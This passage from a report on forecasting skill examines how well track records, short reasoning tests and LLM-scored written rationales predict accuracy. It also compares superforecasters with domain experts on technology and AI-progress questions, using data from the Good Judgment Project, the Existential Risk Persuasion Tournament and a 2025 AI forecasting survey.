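| Two random halves of the same person's questions | 0.74 |
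| Adjacent seasons, accuracy multiplied by participation | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| Adjacent years, from the book *Superforecasting* | 0.65 |
| Adjacent seasons, leaderboard rank | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Adjacent seasons, rank by earnings in a prediction market | 0.25 and 0.18 |

Atanasov and Himmelstein treat 0.74 as an upper limit on reliability, and the correlation from one year to the next is probably lower. Random halves cover the same months, so a person who expected little to change would do well on both if those months were quiet. The person's free time and enthusiasm are also the same for both halves, but they can change over a year. However, the project kept many forecasters in the same training and team conditions for the second year, so a person on a helpful team could look skilled in both years. That would raise any correlation calculated across all conditions combined.

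The choice of correlation matters to anyone using a track record to pick people. Someone who finishes two standard deviations above average should expect to be 1.4 above it a year later if the correlation is 0.7, but only 0.8 above it if the correlation is 0.4. Even a correlation of 0.4 is well above the zero that pure luck would produce.

### What promotion did for the superforecasters

Before the results came in, the project's researchers informally asked experts what would happen to its elite teams of superforecasters. Some predicted that the members, having just been lucky, would fall back to the average, some that the title would make them conceited, and others that the teams would thrive. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the superforecasters' average forecasts in the second year beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

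Stable skill alone can hardly explain why the top forecasters didn't regress toward the mean. If scores in both years followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. Keeping 70% there would take a correlation of about 0.95, higher than any estimate in the table. The bell curve may describe the extremes poorly, since a few people could be far ahead of everyone else, and the project may have judged whether people kept their status in some other way. But the most likely reason for much of the gap is that promotion improved people's forecasting.

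Promotion gave superforecasters excellent teammates, a flattering label and a reason to work harder. Even in ordinary teams, untrained people scored 0.04 better in the first week than untrained people working alone. Superforecasters scored a further 0.065 better than those teams, but the data can't show how much of that lead they would have had without promotion. The project didn't leave a randomly chosen group of top scorers unpromoted for comparison. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that future experiments test how superforecasters would have done without the label. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

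For an employer, the superforecasters' later scores are weak evidence of how well a top scorer would do in an ordinary department. The correlations across all forecasters are a better guide, because most of them were never promoted to superforecaster.

### How soon a track record beats a test

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2018 and 2019, assigned forecasters to research groups at random, which left the groups less room to gain an edge through recruitment. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used one group's data to compare test scores and past accuracy as predictors of later accuracy, and to examine how their relative predictive value changes as questions resolve.

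In the first season, 1,939 volunteers completed tests of reasoning with numbers and patterns, thinking style and political knowledge, which took 51 minutes on average. Only 559 of them made any forecasts, and the main analysis covers the 326 who made at least five. The season had 188 questions, which stayed open for 68 days on average. The second season had 398 questions and used 547 paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session.

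Before any question had resolved, the tests helped predict accuracy, and together with age, gender and education they accounted for 14% of the differences between people in the first season and 11% in the second. The researchers then added each person's record in steps to predict accuracy on later questions. By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance was a better predictor than the tests, and it remained so in both seasons. The best model combined track records with test scores and demographics. In the first season, it accounted for 57% of the differences between people after 80 questions. In the second, it accounted for 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

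The figure of 20 counts the questions that had resolved in the whole tournament, and the average volunteer in the first season answered only 14 of the 188. With so few answers from each person, the early record mostly reflected how active volunteers were. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the best predictor of a volunteer's future accuracy was the number of forecasts they had made, including revisions. After that, past accuracy was the best predictor. By a stricter measure of fit, which penalizes a model for each extra variable, adding track records didn't clearly improve the model until about 60 questions had resolved. Among the paid workers, whose activity varied less, past accuracy was the most predictive part of the record as soon as it became available.

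The gap between tests and track records was smaller when they were used to improve a crowd's average. In the first season, weighting people by past accuracy as well as test scores gained only 0.02 standard deviations over weighting by test scores alone. Past accuracy added more in the second season. A few badly chosen members do little harm to a crowd's average, so a measure of skill too rough for choosing one person may still be good enough for weighting a crowd.

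### What accurate forecasters do differently

Atanasov and Himmelstein gathered 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and other measures from 16 papers. Excluding measures based on accuracy itself, the median correlation was 0.20. The papers scored people in different ways, so Atanasov and Himmelstein then tested some of the measures on the same 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters. In the table, positive numbers mean that people who scored higher on the measure were more accurate. For measures based on a person's forecasts, the researchers calculated the measure from half of the questions and accuracy from the other half.

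| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Making small revisions rather than large ones | 0.45 |
| Revising often | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning ability | 0.27 |
| Making confident first forecasts | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Open-mindedness, by questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |
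| Having an advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness, by questionnaire | −0.13 |
| Answering many questions | −0.25 |

Forecasters' behaviour was more informative about their accuracy than their descriptions of themselves. Their self-ratings were almost perfectly consistent between the two halves of the questions (0.97) but had no relation to accuracy. Tetlock's earlier research on political experts found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea. In the tournament data, foxes had only a slight advantage (0.08), too small to distinguish from zero.

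Atanasov and Himmelstein also put the measures into a single statistical model that drops any variable that adds too little. Reasoning tests stayed in the model with a very small weight when it had no information on past accuracy. They dropped out once the model included past accuracy and the other measures, but closeness to the crowd, confident first forecasts and small revisions still added some value.

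None of this proves that revising in small steps makes anyone more accurate. People who made large revisions also tended to make forecasts far from the crowd's (a correlation of 0.66), so a large revision may often correct a poor first guess. Small revisions would also be easy to fake, since an applicant who knew that an employer was counting them could split one 20-point change into five 4-point changes. Past accuracy is much harder to fake, as long as everyone answers the same questions and the scoring rule is proper.

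### How much of the skill is effort

Many of these findings could be explained by some people trying harder. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 forecasters in the project's first two years. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with time spent on a question before forecasting and 0.49 with frequency of revision. One superforecaster told AI Impacts that making predictions took perhaps 15 minutes a day, but that following the news took several hours. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner write that commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicts becoming a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. AI Impacts looked for the data behind that comparison and couldn't find any.

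In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, rankings were more stable among paid workers, who all had to put in a similar amount of work, than among volunteers. The correlation between the first and second halves of the season was 0.54 for the workers and 0.36 for the volunteers. If differences in effort fully explained stable rankings, the workers' rankings should have been less stable. This evidence is only partial, because the workers also answered about four times as many questions each, which would make their scores more reliable in any case, and a weekly quota can't make people think equally hard about each forecast.

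Effort counts as part of the skill if an employer can expect it to continue. Someone who reads the news for hours because they enjoy the contest may not spend as long on a company's supply forecasts, and someone who had no time for a hobby might do excellent work when it is their job. An employer can't tell from an unpaid tournament score how much effort someone would put into forecasting as a job. Giving all applicants the same evidence and time would measure judgement more purely, but it would miss any talent for finding information.

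### Volunteers, politics and the next few months

The people in these studies had volunteered to forecast world events, and the Good Judgment Project accepted only graduates. This restriction probably makes intelligence look less important than it is in the general population, because a test can't explain much of the variation in accuracy among people who all score well on it. A research laboratory's applicants would be a similarly select group, so the small correlations may be about right for choosing among them. Dropout is a bigger problem, because stability can be estimated only for people who kept forecasting. In the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 71% of the people who took the tests never made a forecast.

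The skill seems fairly general within world politics and economics. In an analysis that AI Impacts quotes, the project's researchers sorted questions by format, region and length. People who did well on one type tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for a large share of the variation. But almost all the questions resolved within about a year, and few required specialist training. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu note that their forecasters probably knew little about the topics they were researching, and that nobody had tested whether the results would hold in fields where the forecasters were experts. They guess that past performance would be even more informative there.

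Tetlock's earlier study of political experts gives some idea of how far skill carries over, because it included questions inside and outside each expert's specialty and over shorter and longer periods. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' scores on short-range and long-range questions had a correlation of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Between questions inside and outside their specialty, the correlations were 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Skill in one setting therefore only moderately predicted skill in the other, even though all the questions were about politics and economics and the longest ran for only about five years.

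## Short tests and written reasoning as predictors of accuracy

A forecasting track record takes months to build, and few job applicants have one, so researchers have looked for signs of skill that take about an hour to collect. Some test the kinds of reasoning that forecasting requires, and others analyse the explanations that people write for their forecasts.

### What the Forecasting Proficiency Test measures

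Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of forecasting, developed the Forecasting Proficiency Test. It combines reasoning tasks, which have right answers, with questions about real events that haven't happened yet. The tasks cover several skills:

- Avoiding denominator neglect, which is the tendency to think 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number.
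- Bayesian updating, or shifting a probability by the right amount when evidence arrives. Suppose a bag is equally likely to be mostly red (70 red chips and 30 blue) or mostly blue (30 red and 70 blue). Someone who draws a red chip should put a 70% chance on the mostly red bag. If they replace the chip and draw red again, they should move to 84%.
- Base rate sensitivity, or taking into account how common something is. If a machine flags 90% of faulty parts and 10% of good ones, and 5% of all parts are faulty, a flagged part has only a 32% chance of being faulty.
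- Pattern extrapolation, such as continuing the series 2, 5, 11, 23.

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the Good Judgment Project's tests linked accuracy to inductive reasoning, numerical reasoning and cognitive control. The newer test adds more specialized skills. According to the abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, base rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of intelligence.

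For the forecasting questions, people predict numbers, such as the 12-month change in American food prices for May 2024, an example from *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues. They answer each question with five quantiles. A person's 25% quantile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below.

The usual score for quantile forecasts is the S-score, where lower is better. If q is the stated quantile at level α and x is the outcome, the penalty is α(x − q) when the outcome is above q and (1 − α)(q − x) when it is below. Suppose someone's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for food inflation are 2.0, 2.3 and 2.8, and the actual figure is 2.1. The penalties are 0.025, 0.1 and 0.175, and the S-score is their average, 0.1.

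Under the S-score, as under the Brier score, people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Raising q slightly increases the penalty at the rate 1 − α if the outcome is below q and reduces it at the rate α if the outcome is above. If F is the probability that the person gives to an outcome below q, the expected penalty changes at the rate (1 − α)F − α(1 − F) = F − α. It is therefore lowest when F equals α, which is when q is the person's α-quantile.

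A tournament can measure how hard a question was from everyone else's answers, but an employer testing six applicants can't. The test avoids this problem by asking about figures that agencies publish regularly. Organizers can reuse a question with a new date and compare a newcomer's errors with those in stored forecasts from earlier test takers. Setti and colleagues divide each error by the standard deviation of the figure's past values, which makes errors on petrol prices and food inflation comparable. Comparisons with earlier test takers may still be unfair if the stored forecasts come from a calm month and the new ones from a turbulent month. Applicants who take the test together face the same month, so the organizer can safely compare them.

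The test takes an applicant an hour. The reasoning tasks give a result on the same day, but the employer has to wait a month or more for the full score because the forecasting questions take that long to resolve.

### How much of the difference in accuracy it explains

The latest abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. The figures for an earlier version were lower, at more than 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone.

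The evidence comes from a study in which 1,194 people completed seven weekly surveys, five of which consisted mainly of forecasting questions. Everyone answered the same two sets of questions in the first and last of these five surveys, and three other sets in between (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*). The researchers used the middle three surveys to predict accuracy in the first and last, so they had to predict accuracy on different questions, which is a fair requirement. But the questions were of the same type and the study lasted less than two months, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would last for a year.

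The 75% figure, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.87, is surprisingly high. Luck affects measured accuracy, so even a perfect measure of skill couldn't explain all the variance. In the Good Judgment Project, people's scores on two random halves of their questions had a correlation of 0.74, so a perfect measure of skill would explain 74% of the variance in scores on either half.

Either the new study measured accuracy more reliably than that, or its 75% figure includes a correction for measurement error. It is unclear from the abstract which is true. A correction could account for the whole increase from the earlier version's 60%, because 60% divided by a reliability of 0.8 is 75%.

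An employer cares about how accurate someone will be over many forecasts, so it is reasonable to remove luck from the outcome. But the employer has only the applicant's actual score, which includes luck, so removing luck from the test would overstate its usefulness. For now, the earlier figure of about 60% is a safer guide.

The abstract also reports that the top 20% of test takers forecast about as accurately as previously identified superforecasters. This is impressive for an hour's work, but the original superforecasters were the top 2% of a selected group. If a fifth of ordinary volunteers can match them, month-ahead forecasts of published figures probably do little to distinguish the best forecasters from good ones. The superforecasters also qualified partly by following the news and revising their forecasts for months, which a one-hour test can't measure.

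### Item response models and adaptive tests

An hour is still a long time to ask of every applicant, and not every task is worth the minutes it takes. Item response models, which psychologists developed for educational testing, provide a way to choose. The standard version, which Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapt to forecasting, gives the chance that a person answers a question correctly as:

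P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If a is 1 and b is 0, a person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone two standard deviations above average has an 88% chance. Fitting the model to many people's answers gives estimates of all three.

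The model can also be used to calculate how much information each question provides about a given person. This is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the person has an even chance of being right. For someone two standard deviations above average, a question of matching difficulty provides 0.25 units of information, and a question one standard deviation easier than average provides 0.045. It therefore takes more than five of the easier questions to learn as much about this person as from one hard question. Adaptive tests, such as the GMAT for business school applicants, use this principle to choose each question based on the person's previous answers.

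Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, applied the method to whole tests instead of single questions. They gave 20 measures of reasoning and numeracy to 170 people recruited on Facebook, who also forecast 15 figures each. The model's estimate of a person's ability correlated at 0.71 with their forecasting accuracy. A simple average of the standardized test scores correlated at 0.70, so the model is mainly useful for showing which tests to drop.

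| Tests | Median time | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six short tests with the most information per minute | 17 minutes | 0.61 |
| The same six, plus two longer tests of pattern reasoning | 38 minutes | 0.67 |
| All tests | 103 minutes | 0.70 |

The six short tests include two versions of the denominator neglect task, which take two or three minutes each, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. The matrix test, in which people complete a pattern of shapes, was among the most informative but takes 11 minutes.

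Merkle and colleagues then replayed the data from 146 of the participants as if each had taken an adaptive test. Everyone started with the most informative test, and the procedure chose each later test based on the person's results so far. The correlation between test results and accuracy passed 0.5 after the first test and levelled off after about an hour of testing. The procedure gave people the tests in much the same order whatever their ability, so an organization could use one fixed order and lose little predictive power.

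The results held up in the study of 1,194 people, where the correlation was 0.67. Reusing the settings from the smaller study gave almost identical scores, so an organization could score newcomers immediately. These correlations are uncorrected. A correlation of 0.67 corresponds to 45% of the variance, close to the 40% for the reasoning tasks in the earlier version of the Forecasting Proficiency Test.

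Reasoning tests predicted accuracy much less well in the Good Judgment Project, where Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of only 0.27. This is probably partly because the project took only graduates, while Facebook recruits are likely to vary much more in reasoning ability and in how carefully they read instructions. Someone who rushes through a survey will do badly on both the puzzles and the forecasts, which raises the correlation between them.

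Setti and colleagues use an item response model for the forecasts themselves. In their model, a person's errors on a question have a typical spread of σ/e^(aθ), where σ is the question's difficulty and θ is the person's ability. A more able person's errors therefore cluster more tightly around the error that forecasters in general made on that question. This gives a less noisy estimate of ability than the S-score, but people get the highest estimates when their forecasts match the expected ones. Like scoring against the crowd, the method therefore penalizes anyone who correctly foresees a surprise.

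### Scoring the reasoning behind a forecast

Most applicants can write a paragraph explaining a prediction, even if they have never entered a tournament. Karvetski and colleagues tested whether such paragraphs can identify accurate forecasters, using 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from the Good Judgment Project. They listed sixty patterns of reasoning, called Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted whether each would go with better or worse accuracy. The markers include using past cases or statistics to inform the forecast and reducing a complex situation to a simple story.

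OpenAI's language model GPT-4o read each question, forecast and rationale, and scored each of the sixty patterns 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The scoring cost about $400. A regression then combined the scores into one, dropping patterns that added little.

On 20 December 2013, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, explaining that time was running out and that Kim Jong Un hadn't shown any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. Attention to timing was associated with higher accuracy, as were concrete facts and agreement between the explanation and the stated probability. Extreme confidence, gut feeling and looking only at the details of the current case were associated with lower accuracy. Only 19% of rationales contained any statistical reasoning, while 77% discussed causes.

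The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, measured against the crowd's forecast at the time. Older methods of text analysis, such as counting types of words, had a correlation of only 0.06. For people who had written at least ten rationales in a season, the average combined score had a correlation of 0.51 with their accuracy over that season. This correlation is higher mainly because luck averages out over many forecasts, so an employer who asks for one written forecast should expect a correlation well below 0.51.

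GPT-4o might have identified good forecasts about events in 2011 to 2015 from outcomes in its training data. Karvetski and colleagues checked this by applying the same scoring, without refitting it, to a separate study whose 24 questions resolved in the summer of 2025, long after that data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 per forecast and 0.46 per forecaster, so memorized outcomes can't explain much of the result.

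Human ratings of the forecasters' written rationales predicted accuracy less well than the regression did. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 rationales on a five-point scale. Their average ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the combined score on the same rationales. The raters strongly preferred long explanations. The square root of the word count had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings and almost none with accuracy. They also barely penalized extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast in the accuracy data.

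This comparison is not quite fair to the raters, because they saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. One of the most heavily weighted patterns in the combined score is agreement between the explanation and the forecast, which the raters could not judge without the probability. The human raters also did better in the 2025 study. Their ratings of a rationale's helpfulness correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the combined score's 0.16. The combined score still correlated more strongly with the accuracy of individual forecasters, at 0.46 against 0.33, and the raters' preference for length was just as clear.

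These findings do not show that writing in a certain way makes people more accurate. The project's randomly assigned probability course increased statistical and fact-based reasoning in people's rationales, but the overall link between written reasoning and accuracy could still exist because able or diligent people do both well. Past accuracy also predicted a person's later accuracy better than the combined score did, with an average correlation of 0.70 against 0.55.

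### Better at finding weak forecasters than the best

Both the reasoning tests and the scored explanations are better at identifying poor forecasters than at ranking good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted people and forecasts by combined score into nine equal groups and compared the accuracy of the lowest and highest groups within each third. The table shows the improvement in each third.

| What was sorted | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
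|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (Brier score relative to the crowd) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forecasters (standardized accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Forecasters in the 2025 study (average rank, from 0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In the 2025 study, a high score distinguished good forecasters from bad ones, but a very high score indicated hardly more skill than a fairly high one. Merkle and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning tests, most of which were more informative about below-average people than above-average ones. The Forecasting Proficiency Test is also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

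One likely reason is that the tests are too easy for strong candidates. If a third of applicants get every question right, the test can't rank that third, and Merkle and colleagues' scoring makes this worse by capping scores at the highest one in the original sample. Harder tasks would solve this. Setti and colleagues calculate that difficult forecasting questions measure skilled people better than easy ones.

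Another possibility is that poor forecasting and outstanding forecasting have different causes. Confusion about probability, carelessness and overconfidence can ruin a forecast, and they show up in a short test or a paragraph of written reasoning. Avoiding them may be enough to make someone competent, but outstanding forecasters may also search for better evidence or keep revising their views over months, and a harder test wouldn't measure that.

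Even without these problems, any test would predict accuracy less well in a strong pool, because the candidates' scores vary less. Suppose test scores and accuracy follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.67 in the general population. Among the top fifth of scorers, the correlation falls to about 0.39, and the test explains 15% of the variance in accuracy instead of 45%. A laboratory whose applicants have already completed a demanding degree and passed a review of their research is choosing from a pool like this.

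A strict cut-off would exclude some highly skilled forecasters. Only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test. If 20 of 1,000 applicants had that level of skill, keeping the top quarter would leave 250 people, including about 13 of the 20. The share of highly skilled forecasters in the pool would rise from 2% to about 5%, but the organization would reject about seven of them.

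These tools are more useful with a lower cut-off. Removing the bottom quarter or third would exclude many of those with clearly poor judgement, and should lose fewer of the best. The organization would then have to rank the remaining candidates another way, preferably by their accuracy on shared questions. If five strong candidates are shortlisted for one vacancy, a gap of a few points on a short test is little reason to prefer one to another.

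## Whether general forecasting skill carries over to technology questions

The tournaments and tests described so far asked mainly about politics, prices and official statistics, so they don't show whether the same skill applies to batteries, vaccines and AI models. The clearest check would be to score the same people on both kinds of question and see whether they rank similarly on each. Researchers have mostly made an easier comparison, between superforecasters, who earned that title by forecasting world events, and specialists in the technology concerned.

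### Generalists against experts before 2022

In politics, knowing the field helps less than one might expect. In Tetlock's two-decade study, specialists answering questions in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields, or forecasts that assumed leaders, policies and economic indicators would change about as often as they had before. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) argues that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, since the study never showed that they were no better than chance. Nobody had identified superforecasters when the study was done, so it compares people with different knowledge and provides little evidence about differences in forecasting skill.

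The superforecasters' reputation for beating experts owes a lot to the claim that they outperformed intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022; "technicalities" is a screen name), written for the research consultancy Arb, traces this claim to a study by Goldstein and colleagues of a prediction market among analysts, in which people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. The 30% figure is for the best of about twenty methods of combining the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, and the researchers singled out that method after seeing the results. It used forecasts from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 100%.

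The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they traded in their own market, but the simple average of their forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. One reader of the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

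Without that study, little evidence remains. In the best comparison that technicalities and Yagudin found, forecasters and health professionals were about equally accurate. Only one study, which is unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They were only 40% confident that expertise helps a lot in complex fields such as machine learning, where it might be better to recruit competent researchers who enjoy forecasting. They also had a reason to distrust labels such as "top forecaster". In Foretell, a tournament run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, Yagudin's team had a relative Brier score four times better than that of a team of designated "top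 forecasters".

By then, George Mason University had run SciCast, a large tournament on science and technology, from 2013 to 2015. IARPA funded it, as it had the geopolitical tournament. In *Announcing*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson presented SciCast as the successor to a prediction market on world events, rebuilt to hold ten times as many users and questions. SciCast was a combinatorial market, in which traders could make one probability depend on the answer to another question. For example, a trader could raise the chance of cheap grid storage only for the case where lithium prices fall. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts of Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) lists the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the main professional society for electrical engineers among its partners.

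More than 10,000 scientists and engineers took part in SciCast, a forecasting market funded by IARPA, and answered over 700 questions. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports accuracy up to 40% better than the benchmarks, a best-case figure for the market's combined price. IARPA described the programme's aim as combining the judgements of many experts, which did not include picking out the best of them. The results therefore support the idea that technical crowds can forecast technology, but they don't show whether some members were reliably better than others, or whether good generalists would have done as well.

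### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes these groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The questions looked from a few years ahead to as far as 2100. The incentives rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, and the two groups spent months trying to change each other's minds.

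By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and the 57th percentile. The gap was not statistically significant.

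Although the groups tied overall, they differed a good deal on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
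| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups forecast poorly here, and the superforecasters did worse. On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress, and the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

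The experts expected more progress in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. If the experts did better on AI because they knew the subject, their knowledge of climate technology would probably have helped them there too. A simpler explanation is that specialists tend to be optimistic about the technologies they work on, and that this optimism was justified in AI.

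The tie itself is also weak evidence. By the formula in the section on skill and luck, 38 independent questions with true probabilities near 50% can separate a perfect forecaster from another person by two standard deviations only if the other person is typically off by about 32 percentage points, or about 19 points if the true probabilities are near 10%. Recruiting more people would not have helped, because everyone faced the same 38 outcomes. Questions with numerical answers provide somewhat more information than yes-or-no questions. Still, we can safely conclude only that neither group was hugely better, and a difference large enough to matter to an employer could have gone unnoticed.

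Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Effort and information, rather than forecasting skill, probably account for part of the gap, because tournament participants had months to think, incentives to be accurate and a stream of arguments from the other side.

Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and continuing the recent trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it beat "no change" only weakly and did not beat trend extrapolation. These results cast doubt on the Arb reviewers' 95% confidence that forecasters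 beat simple models, at least for individuals forecasting technology two or three years out. They also limit what can be concluded from the tie between superforecasters and experts, since neither group can show much of its knowledge on questions where a rule of thumb does best.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant. With 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been significant, so any strong link would probably have shown up, although a score based on 38 questions is noisy, which pulls correlations toward zero. Accurate forecasters did not lean toward either side of the argument. Nobody knows yet which side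 is right, so they may still be better at long-range forecasting.

Another batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Others cover the cost of green hydrogen, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and the share of American output that comes from software.

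### A year of AI progress and the people who foresaw it

The AI Digest's 2025 survey, discussed in earlier sections, covers one field over one year in more detail. Epoch AI reports that 73% of respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

The last column of the table shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals (ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer) did contain it.

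| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
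| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The average of the last column is about 77%, so the people who gave intervals were fairly well calibrated, though only about a third of respondents gave usable ones. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after its first analysis, so that row's interval figure may be out of date. The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks and missed by 20 points on Cybench. Some respondents had assumed that companies would hesitate to advertise their models' skill at hacking. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

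Epoch AI then compared people by when they expected human-level machines. Those who expected them by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. That difference is trivial on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2, and chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large (p = 0.39). As in the 2022 tournament, there was no sign that people's views of the distant future were related to their accuracy on near-term questions.

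Several people known for forecasting AI did finish near the top. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came 3rd, and Peter Wildeford, a regular high scorer in forecasting contests, came 14th. Three staff of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, shared their names. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. If ranks were random, all three would finish in the top tenth only about once in a thousand tries.

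That looks like skill, but the three are colleagues with similar views, and they gained most on the same two questions, by expecting more progress than the crowd on Cybench and less growth in public concern. Their results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Another colleague chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so the staff may have known the questions unusually well. Epoch AI also mentioned Cotra and Wildeford as examples of well-known entrants, perhaps partly because they had done well.

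The leaderboard also mixes people who had different information. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Of the 413 entrants on the leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after. Kokotajlo placed 41st overall but 8th among the earlier group, which is the fairer comparison if foresight is defined with information held constant. Cotra also forecast before the announcement and still placed 3rd overall.

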